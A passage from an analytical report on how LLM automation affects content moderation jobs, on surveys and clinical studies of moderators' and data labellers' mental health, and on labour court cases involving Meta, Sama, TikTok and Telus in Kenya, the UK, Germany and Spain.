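The LLM needed only 2% as much human-labelled data as the classifier, according to the same researchers. If the 100,000 videos are that 2%, the classifier needed about five million, which would take one person more than 40 years to label. Switching from classifiers to LLMs can therefore reduce the demand for human labels as well as for moderators.

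Stronger models may need even fewer past decisions. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59 on random posts when Majumdar and colleagues gave it examples of Bluesky's earlier decisions, and 0.60 when they gave it the full policy instead. Using the examples cost 2.7 times as much as using the policy. TikTok started from a much smaller model, which may explain why training made such a large difference there.

Models can also learn moderators' mistakes. When people checked posts that Bluesky had flagged, they judged about 16% to be harmless. They also found many harmful posts among similar ones that Bluesky had not flagged. A model trained on Bluesky's decisions could repeat both kinds of error. *Case as Judge* (2026), which proposes judging posts by comparing them with past cases, acknowledges that its results depend on how accurate, complete and recent those cases are.

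*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that LLMs reflect past uses of language, so people must keep interpreting how communities use words now. Platforms can update a model with new examples, but someone has to judge those examples first. This work would be permanent, but it would employ few people if the number of examples were similar to that in TikTok's training set.

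### How much the volume would have to grow

The number of reviewers a platform needs depends on four quantities:

reviewers = V × (1 − a) × t ÷ h

If software does a share a of the reviews, the number of reviews a year must grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − a) to keep every reviewer's job, assuming that the time a person takes per review and the hours a reviewer works in a year stay the same. The volume must double at 50% automation and grow tenfold at 90%.

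| Share automated | Jobs left from 1,000 if volume is constant | Growth needed to keep all 1,000 | Years needed at 8% a year | Years needed at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 times | 9 | 5 |
| 75% | 250 | 4 times | 18 | 10 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 times | 30 | 16 |

The growth rates in the table are market researchers' forecasts for spending on moderation. They are generous as estimates of growth in review volume, since part of that spending pays for software. Meta has reportedly already automated half of its review requests, and even at these rates, growth in volume would take at least five years to make up for that.

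TikTok's 94.1% should not be used in this formula because it is a share of removals, and most human reviews do not end in removal. The Financial Times figure for Meta is more suitable because it covers review requests that would otherwise have gone to people.

Meta's reviewer count for the EU has fallen less than the formula predicts. It was about 23% lower in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, while LLMs had reportedly taken over half of all requests by June. Meta may still have been ending contracts, or automation may have gone further outside the EU. The remaining cases may also take longer to review. If that were the only cause, the average human review would have to take about 50% longer.

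Automation can eliminate far fewer jobs when the cases left to human reviewers take longer. Suppose that 90 of every 100 cases are easy and take 40 seconds each, while the other ten take four minutes each. The easy cases take an hour in total and the hard ones 40 minutes. If software takes over all the easy cases, it does 90% of the reviews but only 60% of the work. Volume would then have to reach 2.5 times its current level to keep every job, rather than the ten times needed if all cases took equally long.

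Child-safety law is unlikely to cause growth on that scale. The UK government's central estimate of the cost of extra moderation under the Online Safety Act is about 7% of Market Glass's figure for the moderation services market in 2025. If all of that money went to human reviewers, it would offset the automation of about 6.5% of reviews. If the EU spent as much per resident as the UK, the two together would increase the market by about half and offset the automation of about a third of reviews.

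Laws can protect jobs more effectively by limiting *a*, the share of the work that software may do. The EU's rules on voluntary scanning do this for newly found abuse material. Appeals are a larger source of work. If a person spent a minute on each of the 2.5 million complaints that TikTok received from EU users every month in late 2025, that would take about 250 full-time reviewers, or about 7% of its EU moderators.

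To offset automation, AI-made posts would have to multiply the volume of difficult cases, because software can also review AI-made posts. Excluding Amazon's reports, AI-linked reports are about 2% of the total sent to NCMEC. Even if they rose sixfold again, they would add only about 10% to all reports. General moderation may be growing faster, but AI-made posts would have to equal the existing volume to offset automating 50% of reviewing, and be nine times that volume to offset automating 90%.

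Better detection could add work for human reviewers. Gemini 3.5 flagged about 3% of a random sample of Bluesky posts, five to ten times as many as Bluesky's own system. If people had to confirm every flag, Bluesky would need about 200 full-time reviewers, each checking 100 posts an hour. But a platform that uses an LLM to save money has little reason to hire them. TikTok used its more accurate system to take 41% more action automatically. TP, whose clients include large technology companies, reported that its moderation volumes fell while these systems spread.

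## Surveys and clinical studies of reviewers and data labellers

As software takes over the simpler cases, the remaining reviewers are likely to spend more of their day on disturbing material. Most research on how such material affects them relies on questionnaires. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, also used clinical interviews. About a quarter of the moderators they surveyed scored high enough on a questionnaire to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but only one of the 19 they interviewed had it.

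### Moderators in five countries

For their international study, the researchers emailed contractors of a large technology company in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The 166 moderators who took part were 28 years old on average, and most had a degree. They worked 33 hours a week and spent about three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Two-thirds had handled content showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. Nearly 80% earned $30,000 a year or less.

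The moderators filled in standard questionnaires about recent symptoms. A score above a cut-off suggests that a person may have a disorder. For depression, the cut-off was 10 points out of 27.

A smaller study in the Seattle area compared 19 moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see distressing material at work. The two groups were similar in age, income and working hours. The moderators spent about 4.7 hours a day on potentially distressing images, and 17 of them had handled child abuse content. Trained interviewers, supervised by licensed psychologists, also assessed everyone in this study for psychiatric disorders, and again three months later.

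| Result | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US labellers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD, questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD, interview | No interviews | 5.3% | 0% |
| Depression, questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | No interviews | 15.8% | 0% |
| Physical symptoms such as headaches, questionnaire | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
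| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The paper also gives a PTSD rate of 47.8% for the international moderators, but this covers only the 90 who reported a trauma that could cause the disorder.

Gauthier and colleagues measured the gap between the US groups with Cohen's d:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

For PTSD symptoms rated in the interviews, d was 1.50, above the 0.8 conventionally considered large. But the moderators averaged only about 5 points out of 80. Interviewers rated these symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which can include repeated exposure to graphic material at work. All 19 moderators had such a trauma, but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group did. That person scored one point, so the average across all 26 was 0.04. The large d therefore mostly reflects how few people in the comparison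 group the interviewers could rate. On the PTSD questionnaire, which covered trauma of any kind, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The paper also reports that moderators were 8.2 times as likely to have a current mood disorder. There were three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group, so calculating this ratio requires a statistical adjustment. If three cases had fallen at random among the 45 people, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time. The evidence for a difference is suggestive but weak.

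Eleven of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression in the past, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group. Some of the moderators' episodes may have happened before they took the job. Moderators also had more physical symptoms (d = 0.79), while the comparison group had more drinking problems (d = 0.72). After three months the gap in interview-rated PTSD symptoms remained large (d = 1.21), but the groups no longer differed significantly in depression or physical symptoms.

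The comparison group may make moderation look less harmful than it is, because customer support can be stressful too and people in that job may already have high levels of distress. The US moderators were also unusually well paid, so their results may not apply to low-paid moderators at outsourcers. More than half earned at least $90,000 a year, about three times what Cognizant paid its Facebook moderators in Arizona.

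### Screening scores and diagnoses

Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. Eight scored above the cut-off for depression, and three had a current mood disorder. Doctors use screening questionnaires to find people who need a closer examination, so the cut-offs also include many people who don't have the disorder.

The share of people above the cut-off who do have the disorder depends on how common it is:

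share = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

where p is the share of all people who have the disorder, s is the share of them whom the questionnaire catches, and c is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 moderators have PTSD and that s and c are both 85%. About 43 people with PTSD would score above the cut-off, along with about 143 without it. The questionnaire would suggest a rate of nearly 19% when the true rate was 5%.

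Gauthier and colleagues compare their questionnaire results with PTSD rates of 0.2–8.4% in the general population, but those rates come from diagnostic interviews. The interview result for the US moderators, 5.3%, falls within this range. It is based on one case among 19 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 26%. In a workforce of 100,000, that would mean between a few hundred and 26,000 cases.

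People can also suffer without meeting the criteria for a diagnosis. The international moderators reported an average of 13 unwanted memories related to their work in the previous two weeks, and rated the worst of them as moderately distressing.

Clinicians have diagnosed PTSD in content moderators, but these diagnoses don't show how common it is. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one moderator with PTSD at a Barcelona hospital. Moderators in Kenyan litigation submitted more than 140 PTSD diagnoses, but people who join a lawsuit are not a random sample of the workforce.

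### How often moderators see distressing material

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the about 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. The survey measured distress with the CORE-10, which has ten questions on problems such as anxiety and depression and a maximum score of 40. The moderators averaged 10.7, compared with 4.7 in an earlier study of the general population.

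Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less than once a month, after the researchers accounted for age, sex, location and time in the job. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less than once a month. The increase therefore seems to come mainly with daily exposure, although the researchers call it a dose–response effect, which usually means that harm rises steadily with exposure.

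Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between moderators' symptoms and the hours a day they spent on distressing material. The two results are compatible because Spence and DeMarco compared people who see such material every day with people who hardly ever do, and Gauthier's studies compared moderators who nearly all saw it regularly. Most of those moderators spent about four hours a day or less on it, possibly because their employers set limits, so the researchers could not compare short exposure with very long exposure.

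An earlier survey by the same research group, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, also found more distress among moderators with daily exposure. The researchers recruited through social media and professional networks and asked moderators to pass the survey on to colleagues. Of the 188 people who completed the distress questions, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 24.4% at the entertainment company. Distressed moderators may have been more willing to answer the open survey.

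In the earlier survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for support from colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. Supportive colleagues may protect moderators from the effects of what they see. But distressed people may also feel less supported and guiltier about taking breaks, and a survey taken only once can't separate the two explanations.

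Interviews can reveal effects that a scale would miss. For *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (2023), Spence, Bifulco and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators who had seen child sexual abuse material. The moderators described intrusive thoughts, cynicism and detachment from other people, and some avoided children. The sample is too small to estimate how common these reactions are among moderators.

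### The source of the 34% figure

Avasant's 2025 summary of the industry states that 77% of moderators see hate speech, 34% see child sexual abuse material and nearly half are at risk of depression, but Avasant gives no source for these figures. The first two almost certainly come from Spence and DeMarco, who found 76.9% and 34.4% at the entertainment company. The 34% therefore represents about 55 people at one employer.

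The depression figure doesn't match that study, in which 34% of moderators scored at or above the level associated with clinical depression. In the earlier open survey, 47.6% did. Avasant seems to have combined exposure rates from one group of moderators with a depression rate from another.

Exposure to child abuse material varies too much between jobs for any single figure to describe the industry. Gauthier and colleagues found that 66% of their international moderators and 89% of their US moderators had handled content showing child abuse, a category that included physical abuse. They sought participants whose work involved distressing material, so their figures are probably too high for moderators in general. Neither percentage shows how often moderators see such material, which probably matters more for their health than whether they have ever seen it.

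### Missing baselines and missing people

None of these surveys measured moderators' health before they started the job. Some moderators may already have been depressed, and low pay or problems at home could have affected others. Gauthier and colleagues state that their research does not show that moderation causes mental illness. They found that stress, negative thoughts and avoidance of problems predicted worse symptoms three months later. But negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser" are also part of depression, so they may be an early sign of the illness rather than a cause.

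Surveys of current staff also miss the people who have left. In the open survey, moderators who had been in the job longer were no more distressed than newer ones. People may get used to the work, or the people it harmed most may have quit. To find out which, researchers would have to survey recruits before their first shift and keep following them after they resign.

Employers control much of the access to moderators. The entertainment company would not let Spence and DeMarco share its data, so other researchers can't check their results. Spence and DeMarco write that companies keep much of their own research private, partly because it could bring bad publicity or lawsuits. Microsoft paid for the study by Gauthier and colleagues but had no role in its design or analysis.

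### Pay and hours in data labelling

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* examines data labellers' working conditions. For the study, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15.

Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Mercor's experts earn an average of more than $85 an hour.

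Unpaid waiting reduces the effective hourly wage further. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. A worker with median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would earn $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour.

Only 23% of respondents had health insurance through their employer, which makes counselling harder to afford, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. According to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, many labellers elsewhere also report wage deductions, demanding targets and no psychological support.

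The union survey is bleaker than the Oxford Economics survey that Scale AI commissioned, in which nearly all labellers cited the extra income as an attraction. But a union has an interest in documenting poor conditions. Both results could be true, since people can want extra income and still find the pay too low. With 160 respondents, the union survey can show that these conditions exist, but its percentages may not hold for all US labellers.

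Confidentiality agreements make labellers harder to study. Workers with the strictest contracts may be the least likely to answer a survey, even an anonymous one. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that workers need to be able to organise without fear of breaching these agreements.

Few studies have measured labellers' mental health directly. In Gauthier's comparison group, 31% scored above the cut-off for depression, but the group included technical support staff as well as labellers, and about half earned more than $90,000 a year. *Trauma behind the algorithm*, a 2026 study of people who work with violent content, notes that labellers see much the same material as moderators, but moderators must also weigh its context and cultural meaning.

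Researchers know even less about red teamers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares them with moderators, but red teamers produce the disturbing material themselves, so moderators' rates of distress may not predict theirs well.

### Tests of remedies

The evidence for shorter exposure comes from surveys rather than trials. Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that moderators might benefit from some days without distressing material. An employer could test this by introducing such days in randomly chosen teams first and comparing those teams with the ones still waiting. Gauthier and colleagues call for studies of changes in exposure limits.

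Facebook already lets its moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 309 people to review 32 images in their original form, in greyscale or blurred. Most of the images were disturbing, such as pictures of dead bodies or cruelty to animals. The researchers measured mood and anxiety before and after the task. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

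Neither greyscale nor blurring reduced anxiety, bad mood or unwanted memories. For negative mood, the Bayes factor was 0.05, which means the data were about 20 times more likely if the image format had no effect than if it had one. People who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the hidden details, which may explain why blurring didn't help.

In a follow-up study, 365 people chose a format themselves. About 70% chose the original images, and half of them said they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose greyscale or blurred images had similar changes in mood and anxiety to the rest, and found their unwanted memories slightly more distressing. This may be because more sensitive people chose the modified images. Most people who chose those images still believed the format had made them less upsetting, so asking moderators whether a tool helps is a poor way to test it.

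Only about 6% of the participants in the two studies had experience of moderation. They looked at still images in a single session and could not adjust the blur. The results therefore don't rule out a benefit for professionals who work with videos for months. Lewitzka and colleagues also review an earlier study in which moderators worked with unmodified images for two weeks and then with modified ones for two weeks. Greyscale improved positive mood among 76 moderators, while blurring reduced positive mood among 37, who found the blur frustrating. Neither changed negative mood. Because everyone saw the unmodified images first, the moderators' expectations could have influenced the results.

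The evidence on counselling is mixed. At the entertainment company, moderators who used the wellbeing services had less secondary trauma (symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering), but no less general distress. Distressed people may be more likely to seek help, which would hide some of the benefit. About 31% had at least some concern about confidentiality, and these moderators were more distressed. Of the 89 who had moved from customer support to moderation, half said their wellbeing had improved. Spence and DeMarco suggest this may be because the company tailors its support to moderators' work.

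TaskUs has studied its own resilience training, which teaches moderators skills such as calming themselves under stress. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 TaskUs moderators, most of them in south-east Asia. The average secondary trauma score was 21.1 out of 50 in the first survey and 21.2 in the last. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly. The authors, who work for TaskUs, think the stable trauma scores may mean that the training protects moderators.

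The study had no control group because the researchers considered it unethical to withhold the training from anyone, so we can't tell whether untrained moderators would have done worse. TaskUs also screens applicants psychologically before hiring them. The first survey took place about two months after moderators started the job, so the scores don't measure harm in the first weeks.

Only 131 of the 311 moderators had results for the last survey. The other 180 had left, stopped answering or not yet worked long enough to take it. The published averages imply that burnout among those 180 had risen by about 1.4 points between the first two surveys, compared with 0.8 among those who stayed in the study. The final results may therefore look better than they would have if everyone had answered.

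The study also reports that moderators' stress remained stable, but it did not measure anyone's stress in both the first and last surveys. Average stress was 12.0 points in the first survey and 15.1 in the last. On this scale, scores up to 13 count as low stress and 14 to 26 as moderate. Stress may have risen, or the later group may have been more stressed to begin with.

Attempts to help moderators can backfire. Savio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring images during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported more stress. The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC, 2024) has published a framework of best practices for employers whose moderators see child sexual abuse material. The framework is guidance, not trial evidence, and employers who adopt it could help test it by measuring moderators'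 health before and after.

### Warnings for people who label harmful material

An employer can explain the risks during recruitment. TaskUs, for example, discusses the nature of the work with applicants and asks them to acknowledge it. But a worker on a crowdsourcing platform may see only a title and a short description before starting a task. Qian and colleagues give an invented example, based on documented risks, in which a worker accepts a task about detecting emotions in conversations and finds messages to a suicide hotline.

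The researchers interviewed people who design such tasks and found no shared standard for when to warn workers or what to tell them. Designers often relied on their own idea of what was upsetting, and learned of harm only from indirect signs after workers had finished. Some feared that warnings would reduce the quality of the data. University ethics boards review some academic tasks, but much commercial labelling gets no such review.

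The platform Prolific asks designers whether a task contains sensitive material and lets workers report a task for review. Amazon's Mechanical Turk lets designers restrict a task to workers who have qualified to see adult content. It is still unclear how these tools affect workers' health.

In their design sessions, Qian and colleagues discussed several possible warning systems. One let workers block particular subjects, such as harassment, while another offered a single choice about all sensitive tasks. Workers preferred specific warnings, while the platform representatives wanted to protect workers without interfering too much in the tasks. The sessions do not show whether any of the systems would prevent harm. Research on social media users suggests that some warnings can make people more anxious before they see the content.

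Even a precise warning protects only workers who can afford to refuse a task. People who spend hours each week waiting unpaid for work have a strong reason to accept the next task, whatever it is.

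## Court cases, labour disputes and investigations

Reviewers who fall ill or lose their jobs sometimes go to court, where companies must answer publicly for working conditions they usually keep confidential. The longest-running case began in Kenya in 2022, and the court has still not decided whether Meta owes anything to people who moderated Facebook for an outsourcer. Disputes in London and Berlin followed TikTok's plans to cut moderators. A case in Barcelona depended on whether a moderator's illness was a work accident.

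### The claims against Meta and Sama

Sama, the outsourcer that labelled text for OpenAI, also ran a moderation hub for Facebook in Nairobi. Daniel Motaung, a South African who worked there, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, he accused them of human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would close the hub and cut more than 200 positions. A larger group of moderators sued in March, calling the redundancies a sham to punish them for Motaung's lawsuit.

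Counts of the larger group range from 183 to 187. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) gives 187 and reports that the court has joined the two cases. According to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (2026), the moderators say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while moderators in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. They also say their medical cover was too small to pay for a psychiatrist. Some had cover worth 50,000 Kenyan shillings, or about $385.

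Their lawyers have since submitted about 140 diagnoses, covering about three-quarters of the claimants. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026) lists severe PTSD, depression and anxiety among the diagnoses. The diagnosed share of everyone who worked at the hub must be lower, because people had been joining and leaving since at least 2019. No one has yet tested the diagnoses at trial. In an earlier hearing, Sama's lawyer objected that the moderators had produced only one medical report, about insomnia.

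It is unclear how much the moderators are seeking. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that they want $1.6 billion. But a lawyer for Majorel, the outsourcer that was to take over the work, told the Court of Appeal that they were asking for one million shillings each (about $7,700), or $1.4 million for all 187. The larger figure probably comes from a different lawsuit against Meta in Kenya, over violence in Ethiopia, whose claimants want a $1.6 billion fund for victims of hateful posts.

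All three companies deny the claims and say that moderators had professional mental health support. Sama says it was leaving moderation altogether, so it abolished every moderator's position and did not have to choose whom to dismiss. It also says it consulted staff in January and February 2023 and offered a year of support after they left. Meta says it never employed the moderators.

### Whether Kenyan courts can try Meta

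Meta argues that Kenyan courts have no power over it because it is a foreign company that does not trade in Kenya. The moderators reply that millions of Kenyans use Facebook, that Meta earns money from them and that it pays Kenya's digital services tax.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Labour court, Motaung's case | Keeps Meta in the case, but requires Motaung to get permission to serve papers abroad |
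| April 2023 | Labour court, group case | Refuses to strike out the claim against Meta |
| June 2023 | Labour court, group case | Treats Meta as the main employer, halts the redundancies and orders psychiatric care |
| September 2024 | Court of Appeal, both cases | Dismisses Meta's appeals on jurisdiction |
| September 2024 | Court of Appeal, group case | Cancels all the June 2023 orders |
| 2025 | Labour court, group case | Refuses to pause while Meta and Sama go to the Supreme Court |
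| April 2026 | Labour court, joined cases | Orders witnesses for Meta and Sama to appear for cross-examination |

The June 2023 orders gave the moderators nearly everything they had asked for in the short term. Sama could not end their contracts, and Meta could not give their work to anyone else while the case continued. The companies also had to provide proper medical and psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling". The judge treated Meta as the main employer partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's own software.

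Meta and the moderators agreed in August 2023 to try 21 days of mediation led by a former chief justice, according to Africanews (2023). The mediation failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of asking for more time and then refusing to accept responsibility. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

On 20 September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal gave two contrasting judgments. In the first, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), the judges held that the labour court needed evidence to decide whether Meta does business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators. Meta had offered legal arguments without sworn evidence, so the judges left both questions for trial.

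In the second judgment, published by Kenya Law as *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), the judges applied the same reasoning to the orders protecting the moderators. They found that the labour court had in effect written a final judgment before hearing the evidence, and they cancelled its orders on jobs and psychiatric care, along with the ruling that treated Meta as the main employer. Nothias still says a judge held Meta to be the "true employer", without mentioning that the ruling was cancelled. Meta therefore has to face a trial, but the moderators still have to prove that it was responsible for them.

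Meta and Sama then went to the Supreme Court, but the labour court refused to wait for its decision, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators' case against Meta to proceed*. The labour court postponed further rulings due on 12 February 2026, and the moderators called the delay a setback, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026).

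In April 2026 the court summoned a Meta director for cross-examination. The director had sworn that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators, and that its review system had no surveillance features. The moderators dispute both statements, which matter because Mutemi relies on a Kenyan precedent under which a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work can be liable for harm to the workers. The court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. The parties were then waiting for a hearing date, almost four years after Motaung first sued.

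### Contracts obtained through EU data law

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how five former workers requested their own employment records while the companies disputed who employed the moderators. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. It can apply to people outside the EU if the organisation handles their data through its European operations. TP has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has offices in the Netherlands.

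Three of the workers had worked for TP in Kenya and two, from Nigeria, for Sama. All five helped run the study. They listed the data they knew their employers had collected, then sent requests that a data protection officer had helped them write. When a company withheld records, they followed up as many as three times. A sociologist then compared the files with each worker's experience.

Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied and the GDPR did not, but both later sent some records. The exchange lasted from November 2024 to March 2025, although the GDPR normally allows one month for a reply, or three in complex cases. TP made the workers use an online form and at one point sent a broken link. It provided payslips through accounts that two of the workers could no longer open. No judge ruled on whether the GDPR applied, and the partial replies don't establish that it did.

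Four of the workers received a contract or appointment letter, and the two from Sama also received their confidentiality agreements. The documents gave the employer most of the control:

- **Job.** TP had hired two of its workers as customer service representatives, although both also moderated content. One Sama worker's description of the job never used the words "content moderation" or mentioned disturbing material.
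- **Hours.** TP's contracts set 45 to 48 hours a week and let managers add more. Sama could require extra time without extra pay.
- **Length.** One TP contract lasted three months. The study also describes a Sama contract that the company renewed for a single week, though it attributes this to a worker whom it elsewhere lists at TP.
- **Bonuses.** Up to 20% of monthly pay depended on targets that the contracts did not state.
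- **Confidentiality.** Sama's agreements covered information about employees and company operations, and lasted for five years after the job ended. Sama could ask a court to stop a worker from speaking.

The pay figures in these documents support what the moderators told the labour court. Sama paid 40,000 shillings a month plus an allowance of 20,000. For a 45-hour week, that comes to about $2.40 an hour, close to the $2.20 in the court papers. TP paid 30,000 to 36,000 shillings a month including housing, or roughly $1.10 to $1.40 an hour.

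Five people are too few to represent a workforce, and these five had already spoken publicly about their conditions. But a confidentiality clause in a company's contract is evidence of what the company asked for, regardless of who obtained the copy. Workers could use such records in a labour dispute, although they may need a lawyer to avoid breaching the confidentiality agreement.

The method also exposed gaps in the companies' records. TP said it kept employment data for five years after a worker left, but it told another worker that it had deleted appraisals, training and attendance records after 12 or 20 months. A moderator who wants to prove overtime or exposure to disturbing material would therefore have to request the records soon after leaving.

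Voluntary inspections have had a weaker effect. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Fairwork, a research group that rates employers, gave Sama 5 out of 10 in 2023 after the company changed 24 policies. By the 2024–25 assessment, Sama's score had fallen to 3.

### How the work left Nairobi

Sama stopped moderating for Facebook on 31 March 2023. Majorel, then based in Luxembourg and now part of TP, had already hired replacements for East and Southern Africa and begun training them. The former Sama moderators say they could not get these jobs and, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. Foxglove, which supports the lawsuit, calls this blacklisting. Majorel told the court that it alone chose its staff and that the former Sama moderators were not the only qualified people in the region.

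Meta moved its African moderation from Kenya to Ghana after the lawsuits, according to *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025), by a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ). Outsourced moderators in Ghana earned a base wage of £65 a month, or about $85 at $1.30 to the pound. This is 37% of the lowest TP salary in the Kenyan contracts and 27% of Sama's salary without the allowance. The comparison leaves out bonuses, which might narrow the gap. Meta says it requires its outsourcers to pay moderators fairly.

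TBIJ treats the move as an example of companies leaving countries where workers make trouble for them. The timing is consistent with that, but the June 2023 orders may also have pushed the work out of Kenya. They barred Meta from using Majorel or any other supplier for the region unless the former Sama moderators kept their jobs. Majorel said the orders stopped it from moderating and put it under severe financial pressure. The orders were in force for more than 15 months before the Court of Appeal cancelled them. Court orders in one country may fail to protect jobs there if the client can buy the same service in another.

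### Sama's second loss

Sama had left moderation but still labelled data for Meta. In February 2026, workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had been labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, including scenes of people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. Meta ended the contract less than two months after the newspapers published the story, and on 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, a claim Sama rejected. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama also said it had tried to keep the work.

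Sama's switch from moderation to labelling left its staff just as dependent on one client and led to about five times as many job losses as the closure of the moderation hub.

Thirty of the former labellers sued in August 2026. They allege that Meta and Sama made them review sexual and violent material, some of it involving children, without warning or support. One says a protest about the work led Sama to demand a signed confidentiality agreement. Another submitted schedules on which the working day grew to almost eight and a half hours in January 2026, while the break shrank from 46 minutes to 30. Muthoni says they want 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), or 100 million each, though 30 claims of 100 million come to 3 billion.

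The labellers also want the court to cancel the confidentiality agreements. In March 2026, after the story appeared, a Sama manager told staff not to comment and to refer any journalist to the company. Regulators in the UK and Kenya opened investigations only after workers had spoken out despite such restrictions.

### TikTok in London and Berlin

TikTok employs many of its European moderators directly, so there is no dispute over who their employer is. TBIJ reported in November 2024 that more than 100 of TikTok's safety jobs in the UK were at risk, and in February 2025 Reuters reported redundancies in the company's safety teams worldwide. In August 2025 TikTok announced that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Unions put the number at more than 400.

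TikTok announced the cuts about a week before London staff were due to vote on whether it should recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU). The union accused TikTok of union busting, and dismissed moderators brought a legal claim. TikTok rejects the accusation and says the cuts are part of a worldwide reorganisation. Elton reported in November 2026 that the dismissed workers were still fighting the decision.

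Under UK law, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason is union activity, so the dispute depends on TikTok's motive. The earlier rounds of cuts support the company's case, because it was already shrinking these teams before the vote, but they do not explain the timing of the announcement. Internal messages and planning documents from the summer of 2025 would be better evidence of motive than the date alone.

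In 2025, TikTok planned to close a trust and safety team in Berlin of about 150 people, out of about 400 staff in the city. The union ver.di said the company wanted to replace the team with AI and outside contractors. Union members went on strike that July, asking for severance pay of three years' salary and a 12-month extension of their notice periods. TikTok said the change would make its work more efficient.

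TikTok's count of German-speaking moderators fell by 231 between early 2024 and late 2025, and the 150 Berlin jobs equal about two-thirds of that drop. The comparison is rough, because some of the Berlin team may have worked in other languages, and the count would still include contractors who speak German. But it suggests that closing one office can account for much of what looks like a gradual decline across a language.

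### Illness as a workplace injury in Barcelona

Telus, a Canadian outsourcer, employed people in Barcelona to moderate Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 a labour court there ruled that a moderator's mental illness was a work accident, after his sick leave had been recorded as ordinary illness. The classification affects sick pay, which in Spain starts the day after a work accident at 75% of the reference wage, but usually starts on the fourth day of an ordinary illness at 60%.

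The court ruled on one patient's medical history and did not find that moderation usually causes mental illness, but other moderators in Spain can cite the ruling when they claim the higher benefit. The Barcelona hospital case that Martinez-Sadurni and colleagues describe could support a similar claim, because the clinicians linked the patient's PTSD to moderation.

In spring 2025, Meta ended the contract and Telus laid off more than 2,000 people in the city, equal to about a quarter of the moderators Meta had reported for the EU that February. Meta's total by language was almost the same at the end of the year, so it had probably moved most of the work to other sites. A job count based on news reports would have included the layoffs but missed any hiring elsewhere.

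### Earlier settlements in the United States

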